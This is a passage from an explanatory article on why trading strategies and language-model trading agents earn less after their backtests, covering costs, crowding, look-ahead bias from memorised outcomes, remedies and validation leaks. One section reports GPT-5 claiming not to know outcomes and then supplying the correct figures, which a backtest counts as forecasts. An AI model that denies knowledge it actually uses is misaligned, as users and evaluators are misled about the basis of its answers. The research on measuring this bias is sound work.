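Trading costs explain less of these declines than one might expect. They can widen the gap between a backtest and live results only if the backtest leaves out costs that the live record includes. Wiecki and colleagues deducted estimated costs in both periods, while Liu, like McLean and Pontiff, compared returns before costs in both. Because most of this evidence measures returns before costs, an investor would have had to pay those costs on top of the decline.

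Trading costs were enough to remove what was left of the published predictors' returns. Chen and Welch cite estimates by Chen and Velikov for 204 predictors, whose portfolios replaced on average roughly 40 percent of their holdings each month. After 2005 the average return net of costs was about −0.01 percent a month, or 0.04 percent with the cheapest methods of trading. Combinations of many predictors earned 2.5 to 3.8 percent a month before costs up to 2005, but between zero and 0.2 percent a month after costs since then. Gonçalves and colleagues do not subtract these costs from the gains they attribute to combining predictors.

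### Crowding

McLean and Pontiff found several signs of crowding, which happens when many investors make the same trades and compete away the profit. After a predictor was published, trading volume rose in the shares in its portfolio, and short selling rose more among the shares to be sold than among those to be bought. The portfolio's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors' portfolios, as they would if the same funds were trading all of them. Returns after publication were lower for predictors whose portfolios were concentrated in shares that were cheap to trade, where competition should be strongest.

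Falck and colleagues offer weaker evidence on why some predictors declined more than others. The year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the differences, with each later year adding about five percentage points to the fall. Signs of overfitting, including the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor and how much its original result depended on a few shares, explained another 15 percent. Measures of how easily investors could exploit a predictor added almost nothing. But the year of publication could reflect either overfitting or exploitation by investors, since later researchers had searched the data more thoroughly and later investors reacted faster.

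Liu found that the average decline among the bank strategies was no different for those launched in years with many similar launches. The number of launches is a poor measure of crowding, though, because one popular strategy can attract more money than twenty unpopular ones. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that the decline itself does not prove crowding. A direct test would need data on who held the positions and how much money they had invested.

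### Changed markets

A strategy can also fail because the market has changed since the period its backtest covers. In 2001, American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which made trading cheaper, and automated trading spread in the following years. Funds could then exploit, and so correct, small pricing errors that had previously cost too much to trade on.

Chen and colleagues used their computer-generated ratios to find the 20 accounting items that predicted returns best between 1963 and 1980, long before most of these items appeared in journals as predictors. The items included growth in a company's assets and the issue of new shares. From 1981 to 2004, on average, the items predicted returns as well as before. After 2004, their returns were only about 40 percent of the original level.

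If the items had been lucky finds, their returns should have dropped in 1981. Their long survival is strong evidence that they captured something real, especially since the researchers averaged each item over 65 different ratios, which leaves less room for luck. The later drop is harder to explain because journals published several of these ideas between the mid-1990s and 2008, just as trading was becoming cheaper and faster. New technology and new knowledge may both have contributed. An ordinary out-of-sample test on data from the 1980s and 1990s would have given no warning of the drop.

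Some changes in performance after launch are temporary. Liu compared each bank strategy's launch date with the recent performance of similar strategies. The average return rose by about 0.8 percentage points after launch when similar strategies had just had an unusually poor year, and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points when they had just had an unusually good one. Banks may launch the kind of strategy that has recently done well because it is easier to sell, and an exceptional year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain the pattern without overfitting or a lasting change in markets.

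Returns in the year before launch were a poor guide to which strategy would do well afterwards. Each extra percentage point of return in that year went with only 0.14 points more in the year after launch, and with 0.03 points more when Liu measured the later return against similar strategies. The second figure is lower partly because Liu adjusted the later returns to a common volatility only in the first comparison. Even so, most of what looked like skill before launch seems to have been favourable conditions that similar strategies shared.

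Liu suggests that investors cut their forecast of a new strategy's return by five percentage points for every standard deviation by which similar strategies have recently beaten their long-run average. That looks too large, because the declines in Liu's data differed by four to five points between the top and bottom fifths. In a normal distribution, the averages of those groups are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, which suggests a cut of less than two points per standard deviation.

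## Language models that pick stocks they may remember

Another reason a strategy run by a language model can earn less after its backtest ends is that the model had already learned how the backtest period turned out. Developers train these models on text written up to a date called the training cutoff. A model with a December 2023 cutoff has therefore been trained on years of articles about which shares rose in 2020 and why.

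### From a headline to an order

In the simplest design, a researcher shows the model a headline and asks whether it is good, bad or neutral news for the company's share price. The answers serve as forecasts, and the portfolio buys the shares with good news and shorts those with bad news, usually holding them for a day. Researchers also use company disclosures and transcripts of earnings calls, for example to forecast how much a company will invest.

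A trading agent chooses the positions itself. The agent in Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) trades 56 large American shares. After every fifth market close, a program assembles a prompt that describes the market, the current portfolio and each share's recent returns, technical indicators and latest headlines. The model outputs a list of orders, such as buying a share until it makes up 10 percent of the portfolio. The program fills the orders at the next day's opening price and deducts costs.

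### Leaks in the data and in the model

Look-ahead bias can enter such a backtest through badly dated news. Suppose a company publishes good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the American market closes. If the researcher matches headlines to prices by calendar date, the agent appears to buy at the 4 p.m. close on news that had not yet been published.

Wang measured the effect with a rule that bought shares after headlines about good earnings or a raised outlook and shorted them after bad ones. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 0.07 percent when headlines were matched by publication time and trades began at the next open. Most of the difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close.

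Researchers can fix this kind of leak and test for it. Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replayed the model's recorded answers. If any prompt up to that day changed, the backtest had used data from after that day. The test caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted, but only when Wang chose days on which the agent traded. With days at fixed points in the record, it missed 12 of the 16 leaks in the 2026 runs.

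Memory is harder to remove because it is stored in the model itself. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan of 765 million dollars to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by roughly 318 percent during trading. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

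If a backtest gives this model the original Kodak headline and the model forecasts a rise, the forecast is no evidence of skill, even though the headline is correctly dated. The data are in-sample because the model's developers used them to build it, although the finance researcher did not.

### What the models remember

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their knowledge cutoffs but none from after. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023, could recall stock index levels, share prices and the dates of Wall Street Journal headlines. Telling the model to ignore later events did not stop the recall. Hiding names and dates did not stop it either, because the models could work them out from small clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that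 forecasts for a period covered by a model's training data cannot establish skill, because the model could produce the same answers from memory.

Asking a model what it knows is no safeguard either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. On the 1,340 facts that simple guesses, such as last month's value, would get wrong, GPT-5 chose the correct answer 76 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent by chance. Yet it said it knew only 38 percent of all 2,226 facts. Among those it said it did not know, it still got 61 percent right.

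The researchers then told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before each event. The share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 percent. Asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021 from the standpoint of December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know the outcome and then picked the correct price, $55.51, which a backtest would have counted as a forecast.

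### Returns before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared five published trading agents well before and well after the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o, the model they all ran on. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the middle six months of 2021 and the second half of 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.8 and 13.4 percent, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 percent lower in the second, and their total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower.

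Memory would produce this pattern, but the five matching results are weaker evidence of it than they seem. A Sharpe ratio from half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. The five agents also used the same model and were tested on the same shares over the same two half-years, so a change in which shares did well could have hurt all of them at once.

*Profit Mirage* adds two tests. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators in the prompt, between 69 and 82 percent of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Memory could explain this, and so could a general bias toward certain companies. In a quiz on market events from January 2022 to June 2023, GPT-4o and two other models averaged at least 85 percent on every type of question. Qian and colleagues found much less recall of prices. In their test, GPT-4o picked the right month-end share price from four options only 33 percent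 of the time, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Their questions covered dates from 1999 to after the cutoff, which may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

Gao and colleagues avoid comparing different periods. For every company and date, they measured how ready the model was to name a direction from the name and date alone. This recall score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down", with "unknown" as the third option. They then estimated a regression across headlines from before the cutoff:

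next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall) + error

If the model only reasons from the headline, its forecasts should work equally well whether or not it remembers the day, and d should be zero. A positive d means the forecasts are better where recall is stronger. Without the recall terms, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. For forecasts of company investment from earnings calls, the same increase in recall strengthened the corresponding association by about 12 percent.

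In 2024, after the model's cutoff, the extra effect was no longer statistically significant. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because recall scores were then close to zero for almost every company, leaving little variation to estimate d from. The score also measures how readily the model answers, not how accurately. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the same Llama model kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, although its accuracy had dropped to chance after mid-2021.

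### Evidence that memory matters less

Other studies find a smaller bias, or none. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. ChronoBERT is a set of language models, one for each year, trained only on text published by then. Tests using these models found that look-ahead bias was modest in forecasts of next-day returns from news. A later model of the same kind, ChronoGPT-Instruct, produced a long-short portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, which is 62 and 54 percent of the ratios for two ordinary language models (1.53 and 1.76). The survey treats these percentages as minimum estimates of how much of the apparent predictability is genuine, because the restricted model may also be worse at reading news.

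Glasserman and Lin found that trades based on GPT-3.5's judgments of headlines earned more when they removed company names, even for dates inside the model's training period. They suggest that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its judgment of the news, and that this lowered returns more than memory raised them.

A model can also remember a period without using the memory. Without giving GPT-5.6 Luna any data, Wang asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. But when Wang gave the model price data and asked for forecasts, adding the companies' real names did not make the forecasts more accurate. The main difference was that runs with real names held more stock, which raised their average beta by 0.21.

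The size of the bias therefore depends on the task. A model may remember the outcome when asked about one company on one famous day, but may not when given a table of indicators for 56 shares. Researchers have to measure the bias for the specific model and prompt they use.

### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's cutoff, but this leaves very little data. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a test that ends in mid-November 2026 covers about eight and a half months. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from those months has a standard error of about 1.2. Each new model also needs a new test period that starts after its own cutoff, and two models can be compared only on dates after the later of their cutoffs.

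Hiding company names and dates keeps the long history but removes useful information. A reader who does not know whether a headline concerns a bank or a chipmaker will often misjudge it. How well the disguise works depends on what information remains. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could identify what had been hidden, but Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, disguised cases more successfully by using prompts that contained only price data. They asked ten language models to identify 200 disguised cases. The best model named the right stock in one of five guesses about 10 percent of the time, and no model identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5 percent of cases.

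Models trained only on text from before the test date avoid the problem, but each test date requires a new model. These models are also small. Those that Qian and colleagues tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their training cutoffs. Gao and colleagues mention a larger one with 4 billion, built by a team that includes Kelly and Malamud, who also developed the disputed market-timing model. If a strategy does poorly in a backtest with such a model, it may be because the strategy never worked or because the model is poor at interpreting text.

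A fourth approach corrects the model while it answers. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call their version FinCAD. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score and favouring words with high scores. FinCAD runs the model on two prompts, one with the financial data and one that leaves out the data and asks the model to recall what happened. It then combines the scores:

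corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to a portfolio's alpha. Suppose that with the data "buy" scores 2 and "hold" scores 1, while from memory "buy" scores 3 and "hold" scores 0. With α at 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 for "buy" and 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 for "hold". If these are the only options, the probability of "buy" falls from 73 to 27 percent.

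FinCAD raises α on dates when the model's confidence about which way a share moved is unusually high compared with its average for that company. If the confidence is the same on every date, it probably comes from a general view of the company rather than memory of particular price moves, so α stays low.

Li, Wang and Ma tested five models on five famous shares from 2010 to 2020. The average final value of the portfolios fell by as much as 67 percent for one model. The results for Qwen2.5-14B, in thousands of dollars from a starting amount of 100,000, show why this is hard to interpret:

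| Share | Buy and hold | Model alone | Model with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

All five shares rose greatly, and the uncorrected model never beat holding them throughout. Anything that made it hold fewer shares would have lowered the final values, whether or not it removed memory. Nobody knows what the model would have done without its memory, so the size of the reduction doesn't measure the bias. The results for 2025 are more reassuring. The correction should have little effect when there is nothing to remember, and it left Phi-4's trades unchanged and raised Qwen's final values by only 2 percent on average.

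Li, Wang and Ma also ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio on an S&P 500 fund. The ranking for 2010 to 2020 had an average correlation of 0.78 with the ranking for 2025, and FinCAD raised this to 0.85. Hiding names lowered the correlation to 0.55, and telling the models to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.48. A ranking based on one year is noisy, so the improvement from FinCAD is weak evidence. FinCAD also needs roughly twice the computation and access to the model's scores, and it lowered the accuracy of one of the five models on a school mathematics test by 21 percentage points.

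### Ten models trade Chinese shares

Zhu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun among others, tested ten language models on disguised data and analysed where their returns came from. The models traded shares in the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, each starting with 1 million yuan and unable to sell short. The models received only prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, with numbered aliases in place of company names and dates. They could call tools to screen and compare shares before submitting orders, which the simulator filled at the next day's open. Buying cost 0.05 percent and selling 0.15 percent.

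Replacing company names with aliases changed the reasons the models gave for their trades. When StepFun's own model was given real names, it recommended one company as a "liquor leader", although nothing in the price data mentioned liquor. With aliases, its explanations mentioned only returns, ranks and volatility. Its median return over ten shorter test periods hardly changed, at -2.1 percent with names and -1.8 percent with aliases.

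The index returned 36.9 percent over the full period, and five of the ten models beat it. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues ran a regression across all the shares on every trading day. It splits each share's return into a part common to all shares, a part due to nine styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder. Suppose a share gains 2 percent on a day when the common part is 0.5 percent and each point of momentum earns 0.6 percent. If the share's momentum score is 1.5, momentum explains 0.9 percent of the gain, and the remainder is 0.6 percent. An investor with a tenth of the portfolio in this share gets 0.06 percent from selection, which means picking this share over others with the same style.

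These are the results in percent:

| Model | Total return | Common part | Style | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | -0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | -14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | -4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | -7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | -13.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | -38.5 |
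| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | -43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | -3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | -61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | -24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | -77.8 |

The total return is a median over repeated runs and the other columns are averages, so they do not add up to the total. For GPT-5.5 they add up to 36.9 percent, no more than the index returned.

Only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a loss from selection, and its gain of 0.2 percent is indistinguishable from zero. If the selection part of a portfolio's return has a volatility of 10 percent a year, luck alone gives it a standard deviation of about 15 points over 27 months. The first six models could therefore have been neither good nor bad at selection, but the last four lost too much for luck alone to explain. Those four also traded more, with annual turnover of 73 to 101 times the portfolio's value, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others.

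The winners beat the index largely because of their investment style, above all their holdings of volatile shares that had recently risen. Choosing a profitable style is a kind of skill if an investor can do it repeatedly, but a single 27-month period is not enough evidence of that.

Zhu and colleagues ran 18 conventional forecasting models under the same trading rules. The most profitable returned 86.6 percent, only slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus, but its maximum drawdown was 7.4 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for Qwen. Its Calmar ratio was about 4.3, and Qwen's was about 1.3. The 4.3 is flattering because it belongs to the best of 18 models.

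### Beating a benchmark with beta alone

A regression shows how much of a portfolio's lead over the market came from beta. Here are six months of returns above the riskless rate, in percent:

| Month | Market | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | -2 | -3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | -1 | -1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

Without compounding, the portfolio gained 9 percent and the market 6. The monthly averages are 1.5 and 1.0. To estimate beta, subtract each average from the monthly figures, multiply the portfolio's differences by the market's, and add up the products. This gives 39. The squares of the market's differences add up to 26, so

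beta = 39 ÷ 26 = 1.5

alpha = 1.5 − 1.5 × 1.0 = 0

The whole 3-point lead came from a beta above 1. If the market had lost 6 percent instead, the same beta would have implied a loss of 9 percent.

Conversely, a low beta can make an agent look skilled in a falling market. In 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 3.7 percent in Wang's blind runs, which disguised names and dates, while an S&P 500 fund lost 18.6 percent. But its average beta was only 0.29, because it kept much of its money in cash. At that beta, the market's fall alone would have produced a loss of about 5.4 percent.

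Wang applied this kind of regression to 91 runs of six language models, covering the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. The regression included the returns of the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. No run had a significant alpha. The average alpha was -2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from -4.7 to 0.1. In the median run, exposure to these four returns accounted for 78 percent of the result.

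A single run could hardly have shown skill, since its alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, which set the aliases, ended 5.2 points apart on average. The 9,101 trades are better evidence. Wang compared each trade with the same trade in a randomly chosen share from the same industry on the same day. With no skill, a run would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the actual runs ranked at the 54th. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies.

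In both the American and Chinese tests, exposure explains most of the returns and stock selection adds nothing measurable, even though Wang's agents held a lot of cash and those in the Chinese test held volatile shares. Neither study covers the largest models released since May 2026. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so a stronger one might still do better.

A significant alpha doesn't prove selection skill either. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises a study by Steven Edwards, who had a language model pick shares in the roles of 100 investors. In a test using only dates after the cutoff, a portfolio of the most popular picks returned 29.5 percent a year, with a significant alpha of 9.65 percent. But the 100 roles mostly chose the same large technology companies, and their list overlapped by 92 percent with the model's answer to a single neutral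 prompt. Those companies' shares rose sharply during the test as investors became excited about AI. The usual regression has no separate term for such a boom, so its effect can end up in alpha.

### Live contests

A live contest rules out both memory of the outcome and news with the wrong date. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports that each model received 10,000 dollars of real money and the same prompt. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models in the first season traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a cryptocurrency's price in either direction. They saw only numerical data, not news.

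That season lasted about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about √(52 ÷ 2.5), or 4.6, so a model would have needed a ratio above 9 to be two standard errors above zero. LiveTradeBench, another live contest, ran for 50 days, which still gives a standard error of 2.2. The winner of a short contest among similar models may have been lucky, as in M6, or have held the largest position in whatever rose.

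Longer contests are under way. Agent Market Arena is meant to run indefinitely, and one of its organisers said in AI Street's *benchmarking ai agents in live markets* that no current system consistently beats buying and holding. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a currency-trading contest in which all models trade under identical conditions. Live results accumulate slowly, and nobody can rerun them. A model released next year cannot trade this year's market, so its record will never cover the same days as earlier models' records.

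### Randomly chosen validation days

The same leak can occur in ordinary model-building, without any memory of news. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reported in December 2026 on Everesteer's tests of AI agents that built models to rank futures contracts. Everesteer removed names and dates from the data. The models forecast each contract's volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days, and the score was the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

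Of the 28 runs that validated their models on randomly chosen days, 26 had validation scores more than 0.2 above their scores on private test data. That is a very large error for this kind of measure, since an average information coefficient of about 0.2 was enough to put an entry in the best group in M6.

Overlapping returns explain much of it. The 20-day return that starts after day 500 covers days 501 to 520, and the one that starts after day 501 covers days 502 to 521, so they share 19 of their 20 days. If day 500 is in the training set and day 501 is in the validation set, the model has already trained on almost the same return and nearly identical inputs. When 80 percent of days are randomly assigned to training, a validation day has a 96 percent chance of having at least one adjacent day in the training set. A flexible model can score well by repeating that day's outcome, but in a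 real forecast the outcome wouldn't be known yet.

A chronological split puts all the training days before the validation days, as the fixed, rolling and expanding windows do. Across 115 runs with chronological validation, the median validation score was 0.009 below the private test score, so the typical run no longer had the inflation.

Training and validation outcomes still overlap at the boundary. If training ends on day 800 and validation starts on day 801, the last training outcome covers days 801 to 820, and the first validation outcomes cover most of the same days. A gap at least as long as the forecast period prevents this. In this example, the researcher would drop days 781 to 800 from training, so that the last training outcome ends on day 800. When Everesteer's instructions required a gap, no run's validation score exceeded its private test score by more than 0.049.

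A gap removes 20 days of data at each boundary, and a validation period in the middle of the record needs a gap on each side. The gap protects only against overlap. A researcher who tries many models on the same validation days can still overfit to them, and moving the boundary doesn't erase what a language model has learned from text about those days.
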